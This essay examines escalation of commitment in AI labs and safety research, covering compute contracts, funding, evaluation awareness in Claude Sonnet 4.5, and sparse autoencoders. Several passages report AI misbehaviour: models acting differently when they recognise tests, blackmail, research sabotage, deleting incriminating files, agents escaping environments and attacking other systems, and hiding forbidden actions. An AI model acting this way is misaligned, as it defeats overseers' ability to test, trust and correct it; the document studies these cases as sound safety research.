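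A companion study by Guler, *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options* (2007), followed American companies founded between 1989 and 1993, with data up to 2004. Signs of progress such as patents predicted how investors treated companies that eventually succeeded, but not how they treated those that failed. Investors couldn't know in advance which group a company belonged to, so this is only indirect evidence that they respond less to information about failing companies.

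The ability to stop seems valuable. Guler, in *A study of decision making, capabilities and performance*, found no differences between venture capital firms in how well they managed successful investments, but significant differences in how well they ended failing ones. Firms that were better at ending failing investments did better in the long run, and tended to have more experience and fewer spare resources. This fits the pattern among drug companies, where those with more cash were the least selective.

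### Rivals and the dollar auction

Competition can also trap people who ignore what they have already spent. In 1971 the economist Martin Shubik described a game in which an auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay and gets nothing. Suppose one player has bid 95 cents and a rival has bid a dollar. The first player loses 95 cents by stopping, but only 5 cents by bidding $1.05 if the rival then quits.

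A new bid risks another 10 cents for a chance to win a dollar, so it is worth making if the rival is more than 10% likely to quit. This is still true when the bids reach $4.95 and $5. Both players can therefore keep bidding long after the total price exceeds a dollar, each reasoning correctly from a mistaken hope that the other is about to quit. Both would do better if they agreed to stop, but neither gains by stopping alone and paying for nothing.

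Players who know each other's limits and trust each other to reason from them should never get this far, but real rivals rarely do either. Barry O'Neill showed in 1986 that if each player has $2.50 and bids rise in steps of 5 cents, the first should open with 60 cents and the other should drop out. The argument works backward from $2.50, the most either player can bid. A player who has already bid $1.55 would rather jump to $2.50 and win than quit, so nobody will challenge a bid of $1.55. A player at 60 cents would rather jump to $1.55 than quit, so nobody will challenge that bid either.

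Experiments have given mixed results. Shubik reported that the auctioneer often collected between three and five dollars, though he recommended playing at a party, when spirits are high. In the 1970s Allan Teger ran many of these auctions and found that bidding regularly passed a dollar. His participants often began by wanting the money and ended by wanting to beat the other person or avoid looking foolish. In a related game, in which every bidder pays, Gneezy and Smorodinsky found in 2006 that total bids exceeded the value of the prize even after people had practiced. But Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2010) studied contests in which the winner pays only what the loser was willing to spend, and people there fought less than theory predicted. Because the rules affect the results, the dollar auction explains how the trap works better than it predicts how often people fall into it.

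AI developers resemble the bidders in some ways. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that month, said Anthropic and OpenAI were racing each other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the country couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Anthropic had already cited competitors when it dropped its pledge to pause.

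These arguments are about what rivals will do next, so they describe competition rather than escalation. The comparison with the auction is also limited, because a lab in second place still has customers and much of its spending produces something useful. Labs can also slow down, as OpenAI did when it paused parts of its model development after its agents broke out of their intended environment and compromised another company's systems. The auction does explain why people inside the labs ask governments to restrain everyone at once, since a rule that stops all the bidders protects each of them from the losses of quitting alone.

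### Contracts for computing power

The labs have also committed very large sums to contracts for computing power. *Fortune* described Anthropic's securities filing of November 2, 2026, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company had an operating loss of $567 million after an operating profit the quarter before. It blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes and is a poor guide to the business. The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

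At the third quarter's pace, $895 billion is about 13 years of revenue. The commitments may be less reckless than that suggests, because revenue was growing quickly. If it kept growing at the latest quarter's rate of 47%, Anthropic would take in about $195 billion over the following year. But growth had been about 144% the quarter before, and no company can count on either rate for long. The commitments could be affordable or ruinous, depending on demand.

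Announced commitments can also be less firm than they sound. In November 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI's commitments came to about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026, according to CNBC, the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The figure that matters for decisions is how much a lab would still owe if it changed its plans, and labs seldom publish it.

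Such contracts make projects look cheap. Suppose a lab has spent 60 units of money on computing power that it cannot return. A weak project would use all of it, need another 10 units for staff and bring in 30. A manager who counts the computing power as a cost of the project sees a loss of 40, while one who treats it as already paid for sees a gain of 20. The second manager is right if the machines would otherwise stand idle. But if another team could use them to produce 50 after its own staff costs, the lab gives up 50 to get 20 by running the weak project.

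Anthropic is buying extra computing at high short-term prices, so it is unlikely to have much standing idle. A weak project there probably uses computing that another project could use, which makes it more expensive than it seems under the long-term contracts. This is an inference from the filing, which doesn't show how managers charge projects for computing. If demand fell and the machines became idle, continuing weak projects would be correct more often, because they would displace little else.

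The contracts also affect the decision whether to slow down. Payments that a lab can't avoid are sunk, so they are not in themselves a cost of pausing. Lost revenue is a cost, and it is more serious when payments are due, because a lab that can't make them may fail. A heavily committed lab therefore has a forward-looking reason to keep its products in use and its models improving. As in the second stage of Dewatripont and Maskin's model, using what the lab bought may still be the best choice even if signing the contracts was unwise.

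Some of the labs' funders also profit from selling to them, which gives them another reason to keep investing. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. If Anthropic later needed money, rescuing it would protect both companies' sales as well as their shares. It is unknown whether they would do so, but if Anthropic's managers expect them to, the company has a soft budget constraint even before it needs rescuing.

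### Who pays for safety research

Safety teams inside labs depend on the same revenue as product teams and compete with them for the same machines. A safety project that uses spare, prepaid computing may run too long because nobody has a reason to question it. When computing is scarce, a promising safety project may lose what it needs to a product team. People familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team said roughly this had happened there. Outsiders can't tell which risk is greater, because labs publish little about how they divide money and computing among safety projects.

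Unlike staff at a young drug company, members of a team inside a large lab can usually move to other work without leaving their employer if their method fails. Anthropic's transfer of technical staff to safety work shows that labs can move many people when they want to. The senior managers who choose between projects also have little personal reason to favor one technique, unless they proposed it.

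The position is different for a company or nonprofit that has built its identity on one family of methods, as Goodfire has on interpretability. In the earlier example, a manager with 8 units to lose would run a trial with as little as a 12% chance of success, instead of requiring 20%. If the staff could easily find similar work and had only 2 units to lose, the threshold would be 18%. The threshold therefore depends heavily on whether their skills transfer. Many safety teams want people who can train large models and examine their internals. A founder, or a researcher known mainly for one technique, has more to lose. By analogy with the drug companies, organizations with a single method and plenty of cash would be the most worrying, but nobody has run the same comparison on safety research.

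Philanthropic grants often pay for safety work outside the labs. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, announced plans to give about $40 million for technical safety research across 21 areas. Offering money for so many kinds of work makes it easier for researchers to leave a method that isn't working, but it would not help a group whose grant, staff and reputation all depend on that method.

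A field with only a few large funders is also exposed to soft budget constraints. Once a grant has paid for a team's tools and training, renewing it costs little compared with starting another team, so the funder may have good reason to renew a project it would never have begun. If grantees can predict this, they have less reason to admit early that a method is working poorly. Having more funders would make the threat of refusing renewal more believable, but Dewatripont and Maskin's model implies that it would also have a drawback. Safety research can take years to show whether it works, and short grants from many small funders would most harm slow projects, including some of the best.

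## Safety tests that a failing technique can pass

To stop weak projects, a funder has to recognize them, and results in safety research are often too unclear for that. Bowen (1987), in *Dilemmas Within Decisions to Recommit Resources to a Course of Action*, raised a similar doubt about earlier escalation experiments. The projects in those experiments may not have truly failed, and people may have continued because the feedback was equivocal, meaning it could be read as a failure or a setback. In Staw's experiment, for example, five bad years could mean that a division was a poor business or that it badly needed research money.

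### What unclear feedback does to decisions

Suppose a technique has a 50% chance of working, and a lab has a clear test that 90% of working techniques pass and 90% of useless ones fail. One failure lowers the chance from 50% to 10%. If the test is right only 60% of the time, one failure lowers the chance to 40%, and three independent failures lower it to 23%. In the first worked example, finishing the project broke even at a 20% chance of success, so a lab with the unclear test should continue after three failures and stop after the fourth, when the chance is 16%. An outsider who saw only the failures could easily mistake the decision to continue for escalation.

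Hantula and Bragger (1999), in *The Effects of Feedback Equivocality On Escalation of Commitment*, tested Bowen's idea by having people repeatedly decide how much to spend on marketing a software product. Participants received either clear or equivocal feedback in the first phase, and everyone received bad news in the second. Only those used to equivocal feedback escalated. Half of each group also had a standard for judging the results, which reduced escalation.

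The result supports Bowen, but it doesn't show whether the people who continued were biased. As in the calculation above, someone who has learned that results are unreliable should take longer to give up.

*When Success Breeds Failure* (2003) also found that people invested more money, and did so more often, when feedback was equivocal. Participants who could buy information invested less than those who could not. A lab can often buy information too, by paying for another test. But more testing helps only if the errors are random, because repeating a test that measures the wrong thing makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

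### Why it is hard to tell whether AI is safe

Some of the failures developers fear most would be very rare. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* gives the example of a model that inserts a security hole about once in every million times it writes code. A test with 52,000 prompts would have only a 5% chance of catching this, but a product that handled 100 million coding requests would produce about 100 security holes.

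Other feared failures are expected only in future models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), a post adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. A technique meant for later models can only be tested on current ones. Good results may not carry over, and supporters can dismiss poor results by arguing that the technique will matter later. Because they may be right, it is hard to know when to abandon the technique.

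Developers also choose most of their own tests. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", although benchmarks can measure common failures such as deception. In that study, Claude worked on its own to train models to do better on benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, and succeeded on all ten. That is useful, but as a chosen score becomes easier to raise, a high score becomes weaker evidence of safety unless separate tests give similar results.

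A technique can improve a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. It could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives more carefully. The same problem arose when researchers judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced a model's activity, and when a version of ChatGPT that flattered users did better in OpenAI's A/B tests.

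### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognized

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did almost perfectly on several tests of misaligned behavior. One set consisted of 100 "honeypots", invented situations that tempt a model to do something wrong for its own benefit, such as deleting evidence of its misconduct. Sonnet 4.5 took a misaligned action in none of them, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4, did so in about 11%. But Sonnet 4.5 also showed evaluation awareness, the recognition that it was being tested, by remarking more than 80% of the time that the situation looked like a test.

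Anthropic had further reasons to doubt the score. The model mentioned tests more often as training went on, and internal features related to fake or suspicious content became more active when it read the honeypots. It might also recognize a test without mentioning it, so discarding the responses that mentioned tests would not solve the problem.

They tried to suppress the recognition directly. In one version, they recorded the model's internal activity on a sentence about an AI being tested and on another about an AI talking to a user. They then subtracted the difference from the model's activity while it worked through the honeypots. They tried 14 such adjustments, 10 based on features from a sparse autoencoder, and all 14 made the model mention tests less. The table shows how often the model behaved badly on three sets of tests.

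| Test | Responses that mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% at most |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Recognizing tests probably explains some of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Sonnet 4, but not most of it. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers went too far in concluding that the tests had been measuring evaluation awareness rather than alignment, and that the model was misaligned at a rate of roughly 8%. The 8–9% came from the most effective of the 14 adjustments used to suppress evaluation awareness, and most of the others gave between 0 and 5%. Even the highest figure is below Sonnet 4's 11%. The gap was much larger on research sabotage, where Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of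 the time. Sonnet 4.5 also behaved well on the financial crimes test, where it seldom mentioned being tested and suppression made no difference. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, adds that the model improved in situations it could not have told apart from real use.

The 8–9% figure may be too low, because the adjustments may not have removed all of the recognition, or too high, if they also disturbed the model in other ways. Ten random adjustments of comparable strength produced no misaligned actions, which is evidence against general damage. But in one case the adjusted model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic suggested that the adjustment had either led the model to take every natural action available without thinking much about the ethics, or made it reason somewhat less well.

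The UK AI Security Institute also found that the model mentioned being tested in 16.6% of its scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. But when the institute asked it directly whether a scenario was a test, it was about as accurate as earlier models. Training seems to have made the model more inclined to think about tests without making it much better at recognizing them. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found no strategic deception on tasks where comparison models deceived up to 12% of the time, but could not rule out that evaluation awareness was partly responsible for the result.

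Anthropic released the model anyway. It argued that the most recognizable tests would have looked suspicious to a person too, and that the model's behavior in early trials with real users mostly matched the test results. For its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, it declined to publish full results from one group of these tests. The company said the model often recognized the scenarios, so it did not trust the results to represent behavior in real situations, according to a passage quoted by Simon Willison. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, although this had so far had only modest effects on its behavior.

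### Training on cases like the test

Sonnet 4.5 had another advantage on the honeypots because Anthropic had trained it on thousands of similar situations. The company suspected that its broader safety training had also encouraged the model to think about tests.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied what this kind of training achieves by giving the older Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training. They measured how often it misbehaved on average across three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The amount of training text is in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

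| Extra training | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in cases like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the responses | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the advice conversations, the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it, while in the tests the model had to act. Training on these conversations still worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like cases, with about 1/28 as much text.

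Training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehavior on separate audits, in which an AI system looked for many other kinds of misbehavior. The model trained to give advice did best overall on these audits. The quality of the advice also mattered. Claude had rewritten each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers left out this step, the model misbehaved on 19% of the original tests instead of about 1%.

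Kutasov and colleagues also tried training on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. Their best version reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Training on test-like cases brought misbehavior close to zero, but a good score is weaker evidence about how a model behaves elsewhere when the training material closely resembles the test. A lab that looked only at test scores might still prefer the test-like cases.

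The evidence is limited because the audits covered a finite list of failures and the experiments used mostly small and medium-sized models. But the released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. Other parts of the training also changed between those models, so the newer methods may not explain the whole difference.

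Teaching reasons has not solved the problem either. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, because a method can generalize better than training on the test and still not generalize far enough. Lindsey also cited serious misbehavior by Claude and other AI systems, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, the remarks that gave Sonnet 4.5 away may become a less reliable warning.

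### Escalation without a plain failure

If Anthropic had used only tests that resembled its training cases, it would have seen misbehavior fall from 22% to 15%, then to 3% and 1%. It would have had good reason to spend more on the same approach, without ignoring any bad news. In the worked example from the first section, running an informative test before finishing the project was worth 4.3 units. If a useless technique always passes the test, that value falls to −2.5, the same as finishing the project without a test.

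Unclear evidence also makes it easier for people committed to a technique to defend it sincerely. When the technique fails a test, they can object that the test was unrealistic, and they will often be right, because many safety tests are. The bias may lie in raising this objection only after failures. Nanda warns in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that researchers can very easily fool themselves without an objective task to check their work. One sign of good judgment in a lab is examining successes as carefully as failures, which Anthropic did when Sonnet 4.5 got a perfect score.

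A misleading safety test also makes a charge of escalation hard to prove. A critic has to show that the lab knew of bad evidence, but the test may have produced none. A critic's case would be more convincing if it showed that the lab had reason to distrust the test, could easily have checked it and chose not to.

Hantula and Bragger's results suggest that a lab should decide in advance what counts as success, but this helps only if the test is good. Sonnet 4.5 would have met a clear, strict target of no misaligned actions on the honeypots. A better target would include tests that the team has not trained the model on and, ideally, did not choose.

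Neither example looks like escalation, since Anthropic found and published the flaws in its own tests. It also quickly stopped training on the test-like cases. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models it trained on them, according to Kutasov and colleagues, and it had moved to other methods by the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025. But the public hears about such flaws mainly when a developer looks for them and chooses to report them, so these cases can't show how often labs keep relying on a flawed test.

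## Sparse autoencoders, a safety technique that disappointed

In 2023 and 2024, many of the researchers who study the insides of AI models worked on one technique, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). They hoped it would turn a model's internal activity into a list of concepts that people could read and check for danger. SAEs kept improving on the scores researchers used to compare them, but in tests on practical tasks, simpler methods usually did better.

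### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word in the text. People often struggle to say what any one of these numbers stands for. The superposition hypothesis explains this by supposing that a model has more concepts than numbers to store them in, so it represents each concept as a direction, which is a particular combination of many numbers. This works because only a few concepts are active at a time.

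An SAE is a separate network that tries to find those directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard version. It first turns the activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths z, nearly all of them zero:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

It then uses the few active features to rebuild the original activations as closely as it can:

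x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

In training, the SAE learns two tables of weights, W_enc and W_dec, and two lists of constants, b_enc and b_dec. The function f sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec holds one feature's direction, so the rebuilt activations are mostly a sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. For Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs that turned 2,304 activations into 73,728 features, with roughly 80 to 320 active at a time.

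Training minimizes the average of this loss over a very large number of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, which adds up the squared differences between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the feature strengths and weights the total by λ.

Suppose an SAE can rebuild some activations either with two features whose strengths add up to 5, leaving an error of 1, or with six features whose strengths add up to 8, leaving an error of 0.2. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 1.5 and 1.0, so training favors the six features. If λ is 0.5, the losses are 3.5 and 4.2, so training favors the two features. Some newer designs limit the number of active features directly instead of using a penalty.

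The loss does not reward features for making sense to people, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one means, usually by reading the passages that activate it most strongly or by having a language model read them.

### What researchers hoped for and what they measured

Early SAEs found features for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology in small language models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) applied the technique to Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger Anthropic model. The most ambitious hope was to list all of a model's concepts so that a lab could search the list for deception or other dangers, a plan known as enumerative safety.

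Nobody has a correct list of a model's concepts to check a sparse autoencoder (SAE) against, so researchers measured how accurately an SAE rebuilt the model's activations with a given number of active features. They also scored how well a short description of each feature predicted where it would be active, and averaged the scores.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, explain how that average can mislead. An SAE could get an excellent average score if most of its features represented specific pairs of words, which are easy to describe, even if the rest of the reconstruction depended on a few features that nobody understands.

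SAEs also reconstructed activations less accurately than many people realized. According to *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024), when one layer's activations in a language model were replaced with even the best SAEs' reconstructions, the model usually predicted text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Nanda, who led the Google DeepMind team, replied that people didn't know how to evaluate the quality of SAEs, but guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

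The team worked on SAEs for most of 2024. Nanda later said in a talk that they spent the first half of that year trying to improve "pretty mediocre metrics" and learned little.

### Tests against simpler methods

The most obvious alternative to an SAE is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on a model's activations to detect one property. Researchers can also train a probe on an SAE's features, often using only a few of them. Researchers expected linear probes to do better on familiar data, because SAEs learn their features without being told what to look for. They expected SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar data, because a probe that relied on a few meaningful features seemed less likely to depend on accidental patterns.

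In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported a test of this idea. They chose to detect harmful intent in users' prompts because the task mattered to other people and seemed to suit SAEs. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but asked only for something innocent, such as a word count. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and innocent requests that were not in the training data.

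The score was the chance that a probe would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Linear probes scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on the new ones. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data well enough. Probes that combined about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than linear probes on the new attacks, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

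The researchers suspected that their SAEs had seen too little chat data, so they trained new ones on conversations and adapted the old ones. This closed only about half of the gap. They handled this excuse for a bad result fairly by testing it and reporting that it fell short.

They also trained linear probes on the original SAE's reconstructions of the activations. The score on new prompts fell by 0.048, so these probes misranked about one pair in 20 instead of one in 1,000. The model's activations contained information about harmful intent that the reconstructions left out.

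SAEs did help the team clean its data. One of the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before the final comparison, which probably improved the linear probes too.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from recognizing front-page headlines to judging whether one statement follows from another. For each task, they chose the method that did best on one set of examples and then scored it on another. They did this first with five standard methods and then with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes made the final results slightly worse on average.

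SAE probes also gave no meaningful average improvement on harder tasks, where data were scarce, one answer was much more common than the other, or some labels were wrong. They often did worse than ordinary probes when the prompts changed, for example when cartoon characters replaced historical figures.

The two studies are not fully independent, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both and both relied mainly on SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained. But Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main tests on another company's model. Apollo Research also found that linear probes were better than SAEs at detecting deception, and other groups found that simpler methods were better at removing dangerous knowledge from a model and at steering its behavior.

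In one exception, Anthropic researchers found that SAE probes were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology, apparently because they could use information from the whole prompt. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes did not consistently beat other probes that could also use the whole prompt.

### Known features and random baselines

The fact that SAEs lose to linear probes doesn't show whether they find a model's real concepts. To study this, Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from known features. Each set of 100 activations combined about 20 of 3,200 features, and some features appeared far more often than others. They trained four SAE designs and gave each the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

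All four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, on a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Yet three of them found only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, found 43%. Almost all the features they found were among the most common. This would be a serious problem for enumerative safety, because the concepts a safety team most wants to find may be ones a model rarely uses.

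In a simpler version where every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of the features. Another design, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200, even though its explained variance was about 0.67. So SAEs can work under some conditions, but good reconstruction is poor evidence that they have found the features. These percentages may not apply to real models, because the artificial features were independent, random directions, and real concepts are probably related to one another.

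In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues used real language models to compare normal SAEs with partly random ones. Some of the partly random SAEs had random feature directions that never changed. In others, the directions had to stay close to a random starting point, or the pattern of when each feature became active was largely random. If the usual scores measure whether an SAE has learned a model's concepts, the partly random SAEs should score much worse.

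| Measure | Normal SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Ease of describing features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random SAEs still learned something, since training changed the parts that were not fixed. But researchers had treated high scores on these four measures as evidence that SAEs worked, and an SAE with a crucial part left close to random could score almost as well as a fully trained one.

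### The defense of SAEs

Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected that Google DeepMind's probing experiment did not test the main claims about SAEs. In Marks's view, it tested whether probes generalize better when they depend on a few concepts, and they might not, even if an SAE split a model's activity perfectly into concepts.

The disagreement is about how surprising the bad result was. Suppose there is a 50% chance that SAEs find a model's real concepts, and that if they don't, they would lose to linear probes 95% of the time. If SAEs that do find them would lose only 20% of the time, one loss lowers the chance to 17%. Someone persuaded by Marks might raise that 20% to 70%, in which case one loss lowers the chance only to 42%, but four independent losses would still lower it to 23%.

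Nanda replied that the probing result was only one reason for the team's change of direction. SAEs had failed at several practical tasks, their features had many known defects, and most of their successes seemed "niche and contrived". He thought that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find good uses for them. Smith and colleagues conceded part of Marks's point, writing that they had become much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat linear probes on unfamiliar data.

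Marks agreed that people who had been counting on enumerative safety should probably change their minds, but thought a rough tool could still be valuable. For example, if researchers know that a classifier is wrongly using gender to guess people's professions, they can switch off its gender features without collecting labeled examples. This had worked in an experiment, although deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks concluded from such results that when a method that requires no understanding of the model does just as well, it weakens the case for interpretability in general as well as for SAEs.

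Nanda later reached the narrower conclusion that SAEs are "pretty great" when researchers don't know why a model is behaving in some way and need ideas, but do worse than simple methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. An experiment from early 2025 supports the claim that SAEs help when researchers need ideas. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked teams to discover it. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights march 25*, a later analysis of eight techniques found that studying SAE features was one of the two most effective. But Marks, who worked on the experiment, noted that searching the training data by meaning was also a good method.

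The usefulness of ideas is harder to measure than the accuracy of a classifier. A researcher can always find an interesting feature, but showing that a simpler method would have missed it takes extra work. Supporters of SAEs may be right to fall back on the claim that SAEs produce useful ideas, but that claim is harder to disprove, so it should be tested with the same comparisons against simpler methods.

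### The return to neurons

Researchers had turned to SAEs partly because a model's own neurons seemed impossible to interpret one at a time. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small language model from 0 to 14 for interpretability, and the median neuron scored 0. In 2026, several groups argued that neurons were much easier to understand than these findings suggested.

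*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier comparisons of SAE features with neurons had been unfair to neurons. The earlier work had used numbers taken after the model mixes its neurons' activations together. Arora and colleagues used the activations from before this mixing, and looked for the smallest set of neurons that could explain how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are".

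This change made the sets about 100 times smaller. When the researchers also used a better method to rank the neurons by importance, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behavior almost perfectly, and SAE features no longer had an advantage. Verb agreement is a simple task, but the researchers also found small groups of neurons for the steps in a harder task, getting from a city to its state and then to the state capital.

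In October 2026, Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one language model have a single main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that about 7% more have two related jobs. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the exact figures depend on what counts as one job.

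Cammarata had helped create the older view. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah discovered the set of connected neurons that they later used to introduce superposition, and Cammarata now thinks they misread it. This public admission of error on a point that shaped the field was probably less painful than most, because it came with the welcome conclusion that neural networks are easier to understand than people had feared.

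Other researchers at Goodfire published supporting evidence a few weeks later. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of certain neuron activations each time a language model made a prediction, and its loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. But they tested only one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 and measured how many neurons each needed to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons rose about twentyfold, however, so the larger models give people far more to interpret.

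Two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellows program, also found evidence in favor of neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases. *Part 2* tested neurons on practical tasks and found that they generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

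That last result is very similar to the one that disappointed supporters of SAEs. Neurons take less compute to use, because nobody has to train an SAE first, but they still seem to perform worse than trained classifiers. Researchers who move from SAEs to neurons could also repeat the mistake of improving internal scores, such as how few neurons a model needs, without checking often enough whether the work is useful.

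Researchers may have given up on neurons too soon, but the 2026 findings alone do not make that decision unreasonable. In 2023 they had poorer tools, smaller models, and no AI agents that could test explanations of thousands of neurons. The unfair comparison is a better reason to criticize them, since the unmixed activations were available all along. A weak baseline makes a new technique look better than it is and the older option look less worth funding.

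### Whether anyone escalated

A group that kept working on SAEs was escalating only if it knew of the bad evidence, had a better alternative and continued for backward-looking reasons. Little bad evidence existed until about mid-2024. SAEs had produced interpretable features, first in small models and then in a large one, and studying individual neurons looked unlikely to succeed. Putting more work into SAEs was a reasonable bet, although it would have been a better one if it had included a practical test.

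The period from then until early 2025 is harder to defend. Bushnaq had pointed out how bad the reconstructions were, and Nanda had acknowledged that people did not know how to judge SAEs. Researchers could have compared SAEs with linear probes, an old method that needed little compute. Yet when Kantamneni and colleagues reviewed the published work, they knew of only two papers showing that SAEs did not help with a practical task, and of three showing that they did.

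There was little bad news partly because researchers ran few tests, so this looks more like neglect than escalation. Researchers may have avoided testing a technique they were invested in, but the published discussions do not show this. A simpler explanation is that researchers can publish steadily by improving a score that everyone can compute.

Google DeepMind's team has the clearest record. Smith and colleagues began their post by acknowledging how much energy they and others had put into SAEs, and treated that investment as a reason to find out whether SAEs worked. They argued that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, SAEs should already make something new possible. They would count it as a success if SAEs beat the simpler method or came close to it in a different way. This resembles a stopping rule, but the team published it with the results, so outsiders cannot tell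 whether the team set it before seeing them.

After the bad results, the team paused fundamental research on SAEs and moved on to other work, such as studying models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive. It kept SAEs as a tool and said it would consider resuming the research if someone made progress on their main problems. In December 2025, Google DeepMind described a broader move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and toward problems whose solutions it could test. The company does not seem to have abandoned SAEs completely. In January 2026, the website Neuronpedia announced Gemma Scope 2, which shares its name with the company's earlier collection of SAEs.

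Anthropic continued with SAEs for longer. In the June *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) called them a valuable tool for studying safety problems in the company's models. They also described two practical difficulties. Even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many features concern unimportant details such as grammar.

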